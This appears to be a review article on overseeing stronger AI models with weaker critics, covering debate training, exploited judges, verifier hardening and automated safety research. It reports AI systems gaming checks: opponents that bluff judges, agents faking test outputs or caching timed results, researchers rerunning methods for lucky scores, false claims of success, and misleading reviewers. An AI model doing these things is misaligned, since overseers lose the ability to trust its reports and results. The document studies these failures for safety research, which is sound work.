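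Prompting the opponent to be honest, by confirming correct solutions and criticizing only errors that mattered, didn't help. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like an opponent told to argue against every solution.

The judge may also limit what a good opponent can achieve. In a separate test, the researchers froze the generator and trained only the opponent, using the true answers. The opponent learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

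Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild threat to this by instructing the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than a normally prompted generator's, but training overrode the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at a similar level. A settled goal would be much harder to train away than an instruction. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, in which case debate doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts even in theory.

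### Better solutions from a worse judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the opponent also exploited the judge, but the generator's accuracy kept rising. The generator and opponent were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either Llama 3.1 8B or the players' starting model. They debated the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. In the longer version of the game, the generator proposed a solution, the opponent criticized it, the generator replied, and the opponent gave the final reply.

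After the first 50 training steps of this version, the Llama judge became far less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The opponent had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often called a solution correct in its first critique, then attacked it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. Even so, the generator's final accuracy on new problems was between that of a generator trained with the judge alone and one trained on true answers.

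A judge can be wrong most of the time and still train a generator in the right direction, because training compares solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, correct solutions still get five times as much reward on average. Wells and colleagues subtract the average reward of each group of solutions, so harshness that affects the whole group equally cancels out. The signal disappears only when the judge's decision no longer depends on whether the solution is correct.

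Both teams found that an opponent learns to exploit the judge unless something restrains it, but they differ on whether the generator stays accurate when this happens. Wells and colleagues call their result preliminary because it comes from one random seed. Their cost estimate is for runs of only 100 steps, so accuracy might have fallen with longer training. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the MATH questions, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning to work within that limit.

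When Qwen replaced Llama as the judge and the generator stayed the same, the opponent still exploited the judge, but more gradually and less severely. Like the result with Kenton's weakened judge, this fits both the gap explanation and the critic explanation. The Qwen judge was as capable as the players when training began, so opponents, like generators, can exploit a judge that is no weaker than they are. Wells and colleagues think developers may want to use their most capable model as the judge, since researchers at AI companies seem to regard recent models as no less aligned than older ones.

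### When critiques help without training

Critiques can also help a judge whose verdicts aren't used for training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. For each of five pairs of models, they compared the judge's verdicts when only the generator argued for its answer with its verdicts when an opponent also commented. They measured macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. Their results can be set against the capability gap, measured here by task accuracy:

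| Task | Generator and opponent | Judge | Judge's deficit in solving tasks (points) | Gain from the opponent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 31.7 | 15.7 |
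| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 14.0 |

On code, the size of the gap doesn't predict the gain from adding an opponent. Two pairs have almost the same gap, but the opponent helped in only one of them, and it didn't help in the pair with the widest gap. According to Elasky and colleagues, an opponent helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the opponent's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the opponent was no better than the judge at judging answers, and the judge checked less when it had a critique. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that it had verified for itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether one matters more.

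Where the opponent did help, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge still rejected about as many right answers as before. At least on code, the gain didn't come from extra computation alone, since adding a second generator to argue for its own answer still did worse than debate.

The opponents in this experiment could agree with the generator and weren't trained to win, which made their job easier and more honest than that of opponents in debate training. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about the work, the researchers agreed that their format isn't adversarial. A judge that benefits from a non-adversarial opponent could still fail against one trained to get every solution rejected.

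Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, applied some optimization pressure to both players without training them. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker Qwen judge scored every pair. From these scores, the researchers could calculate what happens when the opponent picks the most damaging of m critiques and the generator picks the one of n solutions that holds up best. The method costs about $500 per question when it includes rebuttals, so they tested only 28 questions.

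On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge rated highest raised the judge's score but lowered true accuracy. A single critique of each solution removed this effect and also reduced exploitation on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critique added almost no further benefit. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped much more than looking for the strongest one.

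An example from Gould and colleagues suggests why a more damaging critique isn't always a better one. The problem asks how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposed solution was a wrong formula. For a center with two neighbors, the formula gives 6. The strongest critique claimed that the true value is 4, and the judge then gave the solution no chance of being right. The true value is 5, since it takes one step to reach a neighbor, one to return and three more on average to reach the other. Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample, although the opponent's value was also wrong. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a false claim, and a similar claim about a correct solution might have led it to reject that solution.

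The studies also disagree about rebuttals. They made no measurable difference in Elasky's experiment. In Gould's, they helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. In Kenton's, they helped only the weakened judge. Rebuttals may be most useful when the judge would otherwise believe false objections. Elasky's opponents could simply agree with a good answer, which left little to rebut, while Gould's had instructions never to concede and Kenton's learned to bluff. This doesn't explain why rebuttals hurt on formal proofs, where a confident defense may have been as hard to check as the attack.

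Researchers also disagree about whether the opponent needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, a frozen opponent worked no better than none, and they conclude that the opponent must train alongside the generator. Gould and colleagues found that an untrained opponent provides nearly all of the benefit. A difference in optimization pressure could explain the conflicting results. Gould and colleagues' strongest selection, the best of 20 solutions, moves the generator by at most about 2 nats of KL divergence, which may be too little to find an untrained opponent's blind spots. Over a long training run, a generator has time to learn which errors a frozen opponent misses and exploit it like any other fixed critic.

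## Other ways to make a weak critic harder to exploit

Debate training needs an opponent about as capable as the generator, and that opponent can learn to mislead the judge. A developer can also keep the same weak critic and change how it works or what happens to its verdicts. Experiments by Zhou suggest that the simplest approach, consulting several critics and accepting only what all of them accept, gives little protection.

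### Errors that fool several critics

After training the 4-billion-parameter generator to win its own approval, Zhou showed its answers to critics that had taken no part in the training, and measured how many of the wrong ones they accepted:

| Critic | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the generator's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
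| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the run in which the panel held up best. Averaged over three runs, its rate rose from 44% to 65%.

The errors therefore transfer to critics from other companies and to a critic 3.5 times the generator's size. The panel did barely better than its strictest member, Llama. Even if the three critics erred independently at these rates, they would all accept 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the wrong answers. So most of the panel's errors come from how often each critic errs, and the rest come from the overlap between their errors.

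Zhou explains the overlap by assuming that all the critics respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a generator's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three critics accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each critic alone accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, a panel that requires all three to accept would pass 12.5% of wrong answers. It instead passes 36.5%, because all three tend to accept the same plausible answers. Once training has made every wrong answer plausible, the panel passes 73%. A majority vote has the same weakness, as does any other rule under which an extra vote in favor never turns an acceptance into a rejection.

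Using the panel as the reward didn't help either. The panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 73%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen critic outside the panel went from 56% to 85%. A generator that has to satisfy three critics seems to learn errors that convince other critics too. When Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma 3 12B as the generator, though, exploitation appeared in only three of five runs.

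### Making the critic answer first

A critic that reads a solution may follow its reasoning instead of checking it. Telling the critic to solve the problem itself, and to reject the solution when unsure, had little effect, and it still accepted 71.9% of the exploited wrong answers. Zhou then required the critic to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted a solution as accepted only if they matched. The false positive rate dropped to 1.2%, although the critic could see the solution throughout. The sample had only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is probably a single mistake. With the same rule, a Llama critic accepted 3.5%.

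The rule has a simple justification. If the critic reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong solution only when it makes the same mistake. Therefore

false positive rate ≤ 1 − a,

where a is the critic's accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong. Zhou's critic solved 93% of the problems by itself, which puts the limit at 7%. A critic with a much higher rate, such as 71.9%, can't be answering independently.

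Zhou attributes the improvement to the critic committing to an answer, but part of it may come from the critic reasoning before its verdict. The standard instructions ask only for scores and an explanation in a fixed format, which leaves little room to work out the problem first. The committing critic almost certainly wrote out its working, because it gave the right answer 97% of the time, while the same model solves only about 30% of these questions when its reasoning is suppressed.

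Zhou also trained a generator with a stricter version of the rule, in which the critic never sees the solution and the reward depends only on whether the answers match. Over three runs, the critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The rule prevented exploitation, but the generator's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

### When the critic can't solve the problem

In these tests the critic was far better at the task than the generator, because Zhou had suppressed only the generator's reasoning. The gap is reversed when a weak critic oversees a strong generator.

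Suppose a generator can solve 80 of 100 problems, while its critic can solve 60 and always gives the same answer to a given problem. The generator can win approval on all 100 problems only by reproducing the critic's answers, which would lower its accuracy from 80% to 60%. Zhou's limit allows this because the generator would then get wrong exactly the 40 problems that the critic gets wrong, so a is zero and the limit is 100%. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes the two models' errors are largely independent.

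The critic's mistakes do less damage if they vary from one attempt to the next. The critic's answer may then match the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and training can tolerate the noise. Having the critic commit to its answer first can stop a generator from talking it into an error, but can't supply knowledge that the critic lacks.

Zhou's closest test of this limit used programming problems. A generator with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a critic selected the one it liked best. A program has no single answer to match, so the critic committed to a sketch of its own solution. Zhou measured how far the critic's approval of the selected programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests:

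| Critic | Judging directly | Committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |

Committing to its own solution helped the larger critic, but the smaller one did slightly worse because its solutions were mostly wrong. The smaller critic was the same model as the generator, so the method did not help even when the two were equally able. The test included no critic weaker than the generator, but a weaker critic would probably do no better.

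### Objections that a tool can check

The opponents in the debate experiments learned to bluff because a judge they could persuade decided the reward. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, leave that decision to a tool. Their method for training a model to write biographies goes like this:

1. The generator writes a biography of four or eight sentences.
2. The critic names the claim most likely to be false and the sentence that contains it. It might report that the second sentence wrongly has Albert Einstein born in New York City.
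3. The tool confirms that the sentence makes this claim, which stops the critic from inventing one, and checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.

Both models then train on the results with DPO. The method needs fewer checks because an answer is fully correct exactly when it passes the test it is most likely to fail. A perfect critic would therefore need to name only one claim.

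A real critic misses some errors. If it finds the error in a flawed answer with probability d, that answer earns 1 − d on average, while a flawless answer always earns 1. Among flawed answers, training therefore favors the kinds of error the critic is least likely to find. False accusations don't lower the generator's reward, so the main danger is errors the critic never finds.

With an 8-billion-parameter generator and eight-sentence biographies, the share of stated facts that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. A conventional reward model reached only 72.3%.

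*RLAC* kept its critic useful for longer by training it alongside the generator. When the critic was frozen instead, soon about 81% of the claims it objected to were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic after 16 rounds. On programming problems, the critic proposes a test meant to make the program fail. The share of tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds with a frozen critic, but stayed above 39% with the trained one.

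The effect on the generators was less clear. With 4-billion-parameter models, the generator trained with the frozen critic wrote biographies that were 82.5% accurate, compared with 81.7% for the generator whose critic was also trained. But its biographies contained fewer correct facts (17.8 on average, compared with 21.6), so it had partly avoided errors by saying less. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the generator trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of problems and the other solved 93.3%, a difference of about two problems.

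The tool matters more than the critic. When the researchers replaced the tool's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. To check a generator's program, the tool runs the critic's test on it and on a reference program, then compares the outputs. A 7-billion-parameter model, the same size as the generators, wrote the reference programs, and the researchers kept those that passed the existing tests. A much more capable generator might correctly handle a case that the reference program gets wrong, and lose its reward for doing so.

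The biography experiments don't test a capability gap, because the generator and critic started from the same model. A weaker critic has a better chance with this method than it would as a judge, since it only has to suspect one error, not prove it. But if it can't recognize a kind of error at all, no tool will check for it. The method also needs claims that a tool can settle, so it works better for checking a person's birthplace than for judging whether a research plan is sound.

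### Critiques as advice

A critic can also help without any control over the reward. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic doesn't approve answers, so the generator has nothing to gain by misleading it.

They tested this with Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, and with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 1.7-billion-parameter critic. In the last two columns, a question counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right:

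| Test | Generator | One attempt, no critique | One attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, no critique | 16 attempts, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4 | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4 | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | Qwen3 8B | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The maths result involves a clear capability gap, because the critic solved only 40% of the problems in one attempt. However, the gain was small, as the critiques helped solve only two more of the 60 problems.

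It is also unclear how much the advice helped, because in no run did the strong model revise its answer without a critique. One comparison suggests that the chance to revise accounts for much of the gain in following instructions. Jin and colleagues took critiques that had led the strong model to change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused them for other answers to the same question. On instruction following, success over 16 attempts was still 88.0% with these critiques, close to the 90.8% with ordinary ones. On the science questions, the bad critiques lowered the figure to 83.3%, which eliminated the gain and shows that a strong model can fail to recognize bad advice from a weak one.

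Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critic. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the critic comments on them, and the strong model revises them. A critique is useful for training if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. For each critique that passes this filter, training minimizes

Σ KL( π(· | x, y) ‖ π(· | x, f, y) ),

where x is the question, y is the part of the answer written so far, f is the critique and π gives the generator's probabilities for the next token. The sum runs over the positions in the original answer. In effect, the generator learns to continue its answer as it would have done after reading the critique.

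Phi-4's average score on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on science questions went from 38.2% to 42.7% midway through training, but fell back to 39.3% by the end.

The filter requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct, which is a serious problem for a method meant for tasks that the overseer can't judge. A developer with an answer key could use it directly as the reward, and Jin and colleagues don't report how well that would have worked. If the weak critic had to decide which revisions were correct, the generator could again gain from misleading it. The advice needs no answer key during normal use, but it gives the developer no assurance that the final answer is right.

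### Repairing the check as it fails

A frozen critic gives the generator a fixed target, and *RLAC* is one of several attempts to avoid this by continuing to train the critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied another approach, prover-verifier games, with language models in 2024. In these games, the generator (the prover) and the critic (the verifier) train in alternating rounds to make solutions easier to check.

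*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to automated tests that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, such as fixing a bug. These tests are often easy to cheat. When the researchers asked three leading models to pass the tests of 1,860 tasks without doing the work, the models succeeded on 409. One agent, which had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, instead replaced the program that reports the sizes with a script that printed the expected text.

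The repair process uses a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to protect the tests against stronger ones:

1. A program moves the tests to a separate environment and copies over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce.
2. The weaker model, acting as the attacker, reads the test code and tries to pass without completing the task.
3. If an attack succeeds, the weaker model proposes a repair to the tests or to the list of copied files.
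4. The repair has to pass a review, accept stored honest solutions, and allow a new honest attempt to succeed.
5. The attacker starts again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues then told stronger models to attack the repaired tests. The results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, show the share of attempts that succeeded:

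| Stage | Honest attempts | Attacks without the test code | Attacks with the test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The process cost about $1.45 per task and barely affected honest work. Its benefit depended heavily on letting the weaker attacker read the test code. When the weaker attacker couldn't read it, Opus 5 still succeeded 91.2% of the time after the repairs when given the test code. Knowing exactly how a check works can therefore make up for some lack of ability, but a critic reading an unfamiliar proof doesn't have that advantage.

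Repeated attacks also found problems that a single repair would have missed. One task was to write a faster program for averaging large sets of numbers. The attacker's program gave correct results while the tests checked them, then returned zeros while the tests measured its speed. The first repair checked every timed result, but the input never changed, so the attacker's program computed the correct result once and kept returning it. The next repair supplied new input each time.

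The checks on repairs also matter, because a test that rejects everything would block all cheating but would reject honest solutions too. When Zeng and colleagues removed all of these checks, the success rate of attacks with the test code fell further, to 57.5%, but the honest success rate also fell, to 71.2%.

The repaired tests were harder for all three stronger models to cheat, including on two other sets of tasks. But on those two sets, Opus 5 with access to the test code still succeeded in 74% and 81% of its attacks. The researchers didn't have a stronger model make the repairs, so the results don't show how much protection was lost by using a weaker one.

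The researchers also kept only tasks that the weaker model could complete, with access to a reference solution, after the tests had moved to the separate environment. Each repair then required a new honest solution. Dropping that requirement left the honest success rate at 91.5%, so developers might manage without it on harder tasks, but the success rate of attacks with the test code rose to 73.2%.

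The attackers in the final evaluation had three attempts per task and no training. Even without the test code, Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once on 17.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks after the last round of repairs. A generator in training would get many more attempts, and the generators that Lyu and colleagues trained switched to another trick soon after the critic was patched. Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing the repairs while a generator trains, but they haven't tested whether a weaker model could keep up.

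## Overseeing research models with a trusted weaker critic

The weaker model in Zeng and colleagues' experiment repaired automated tests, so a program still determined whether an agent had completed its task. For much AI research, nobody can write such a test. One proposal is to let an older or smaller model judge the research of a newer one. This *trusted weaker critic* is less capable than the model it oversees, but its developers have more reason to trust it, because they have tested it longer or it is too weak to carry out a hidden plan.

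### Trust and ability

Kenton and colleagues expect something like this to happen in training. Their best guess is that current models will supply the reward for training the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that extends nested oversight to safety research. Models of generation N work with human researchers on making generation N+1 safe. Together they estimate the probability that the new model is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess generation N+2. The hope is that the capability gap at each step is small enough for the older model to do this work.

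The main argument for a weaker critic is trust. Developers have had more time to discover an older model's faults, and copies of the newest model might judge each other's work too leniently. A smaller critic is also cheaper to run.

A critic can only report flaws it finds, which is the argument for using one as strong as the research model. Suppose a weaker critic finds 60% of serious flaws and reports all of them, while an equally strong one finds 90%. The strong critic catches more flaws as long as it reports over two thirds of those it finds. But a scheming critic would probably hide only the flaws that mattered to its plan, so it could report nearly every flaw in tests and still hide those in real work. A developer should therefore prefer the strong critic if they mostly fear honest mistakes, but has a reason to accept the weaker one if they fear sabotage.

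Using an older model doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. An older model from the same company may therefore miss the newer model's errors.

### How much laboratories already rely on models

Models already do much of the work that a critic would have to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents built to study how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and reports that the agents outperform human researchers at this task.

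Models also judge other models during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI uses language models to read transcripts and produce scores that help set the reward. The review is about an accident in which some of these graders could see the private reasoning of the models being trained. The same kind of accident affected 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes of three Anthropic models.

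*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This is separate from the capability gap. A laboratory that starts running twice as many experiments needs more oversight even if its models stay the same, and it gets no oversight from good monitoring tools that it doesn't use.

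Automation could widen or narrow the oversight gap. Models leave detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, and developers can monitor them continuously. But models also produce more work to review, and people who no longer write the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors in it. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. They propose that companies review how well their past oversight worked and track how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert controls.

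### Why research is harder to judge than maths problems

Most experiments on exploitation used tasks with known answers, which let researchers see when a critic was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, where success is verifiable, from *fuzzy* ones, which lack clear criteria. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's behavior after deployment. People who can't judge such work reliably also can't tell whether a critic has judged it well.

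Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much safety research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and is more concerned about conceptual work. A critic can also check part of an empirical paper by rerunning its code. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. Even an older model may therefore soon be able to confirm that a paper's numbers are real, though this would not show that the conclusion follows from them.

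Research outputs are also long. Kenton and colleagues note that one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, which makes quick human judgements impractical. A critic may have to read an attempt this long in pieces, and could miss a flaw that it would see only by comparing distant pieces.

Some errors may not look like errors to a reviewer. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI doing research writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could see the file name and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

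In most sciences, later experiments expose many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on this is too dangerous for safety assessments, because the developer may already have deployed a misaligned model by the time a mistake is found.

More papers don't necessarily make a conclusion more reliable. Suppose ten papers all indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because AI researchers share weights and training data. A critic that checks each paper separately could approve all ten correctly and still leave the developer with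 far too much confidence.

### What a rising false positive rate does to accepted research

Even a moderate rise in false positives can make a critic useless when good results are rare. In Wang's experiment, the false positive rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen critic rose from 16% to 47% while the smaller generator trained against it. Wang had set the acceptance threshold so that the critic accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

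Suppose a critic of research has the same error rates, and 20 of every 100 results it sees are sound. It accepts 16 of the 20 sound results. At first it also accepts 16% of the 80 flawed results, or about 13, so 56% of the results it accepts are sound. Once it accepts 47% of the flawed results, or about 38, that share falls to 30%.

The general formula is

share of accepted results that are sound = st / (st + (1 − s)f),

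where s is the share of all results that are sound, t is the share of sound results that the critic accepts, and f is its false positive rate. With t fixed at 80%, the formula gives:

| Sound results before review | Sound among accepted, f = 16% | Sound among accepted, f = 47% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 16% |
| 20% | 56% | 30% |
| 50% | 83% | 63% |
| 80% | 95% | 87% |

The calculation assumes that the critic still accepts 80% of sound results after its false positive rate rises. This assumption has little effect on the conclusion, because in the 20% case, even a critic that accepted every sound result would raise the final figure only from 30% to 35%.

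The false positive rate matters much more. If only 20% of all results are sound, the critic can accept at most 2.2% of the flawed ones for 90% of accepted results to be sound. Wang's critic accepted far more than that even before training, although it was about 15 times the size of the generator and was judging school maths. A critic weaker than the researcher it oversees could easily do worse.

The share of sound results can also fall to zero, because some research tasks have no solution. Any success that a critic accepts on such a task is a false positive. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

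### Selection without training

A developer can put pressure on a critic without training anything against it. Suppose a critic wrongly accepts 5% of flawed attempts, and its errors are independent. If a research model makes 20 flawed attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

With five attempts, the chance is 23%. To keep that chance at 5% over 20 attempts, the critic could accept only about 0.26% of flawed attempts.

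A second critic with the same error rate would achieve this only if it didn't share the first critic's errors, but critics tend to share errors. If the second critic accepts half of the flawed attempts that fool the first, the chance is still 40%.

The independence of one critic's errors across attempts is also an assumption. If all 20 attempts contain the same flaw and the critic always gives that flaw the same verdict, repeated attempts don't raise the risk above 5%. But a research model that finds a flaw the critic always accepts can use it every time.

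Benchmarks have the same problem, because scores are partly luck. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores include normally distributed noise, the best score will overstate its method's quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of that noise. Picking the best of 150 corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 4 nats by the formula Gao and colleagues used. In Wang's runs with the smaller generator and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen critic, exploitation passed the lower threshold at 5 to 7 nats. Selection achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning does, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but this difference makes the selection more worrying.

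### AI researchers judged by benchmarks and by copies of themselves

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a study of automated safety research that involved selecting among about 150 attempts. AI researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five researchers at a time proposed training methods, each of which trained a model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the researchers used the scores to design their next methods.

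Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the critic, so there was no capability gap between them. Before each run, one copy checked the code for forbidden data or help from a stronger model, and another checked that the code matched the written description of the method. Afterwards, a monitor searched the whole record, including the researcher's private reasoning, for cheating.

The methods did generalize. For all ten behaviors, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, and the best AI method won for all seven behaviors people had worked on. They warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the AI score is the best of about 150.

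The monitor's search turned up confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the AI researcher reran an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight were attempts to mislead the reviewer that approved methods (some cases fit more than one description). Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

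These figures are encouraging, but they include only the cheating that Opus 4.8 found in work by other copies of Opus 4.8, so they miss any tricks that Opus 4.8 wouldn't recognize as cheating. Chen and colleagues also say that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking model might manipulate the evaluation itself.

The study guarded well against selection bias. When several methods led the ranking, the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among them. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behavior in simulated conversations. They had not used Petri to select anything, so a lucky Petri score could not have influenced the choice. The chosen methods improved on the untrained models for almost every behavior and conversation length.

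In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on a general index of capability, created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Here the search was optimizing the Petri score, so the 65% may be partly luck or exploitation. The experiment shows that a slightly weaker model can improve a stronger one when it has an external measure to work with, but not that it could judge the stronger model's research without one.

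### AI researchers judged by experts

Benchmarks can't measure whether a paper answers its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power.

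The human experts rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and drew broad conclusions from weak evidence. One expert said an agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

AI critics had already raised many of the same objections. Each agent could send drafts to a copy of itself that saw only the paper, and to three outside review tools. The expert on the other paper said its main examples looked hand-picked. The agent's own reviewer had made the same objection, calling them "the friendliest possible case", and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

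The AI critics mainly erred in judging how much each problem mattered. They listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally serious. The agents responded to fundamental objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing the research. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its assessment too much weight and cited it in their final reports. When a generator can choose which critic to believe, using several critics can weaken oversight, because the generator may follow the most lenient one.

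Kirgis and colleagues see signs that Opus 4.8 is a better critic than researcher, but they point out that both papers were bad, so a critic that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

The human verdicts aren't a perfect reference standard either. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Peer review is also noisy. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Noise is unlikely to explain these two rejections, given the low scores and detailed objections, but it would be a serious problem when comparing two critics with similar error rates.

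Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a less favorable account of AI critics, based on personal experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On hard tasks, AI write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewer that the work had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for the kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated tended to achieve less but look better, so a reviewer's score could be a poor guide to progress. Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. This is one user's account of unusually difficult tasks, but it describes the same kind of failure as the training experiments, even though nobody was using this work to train the models.

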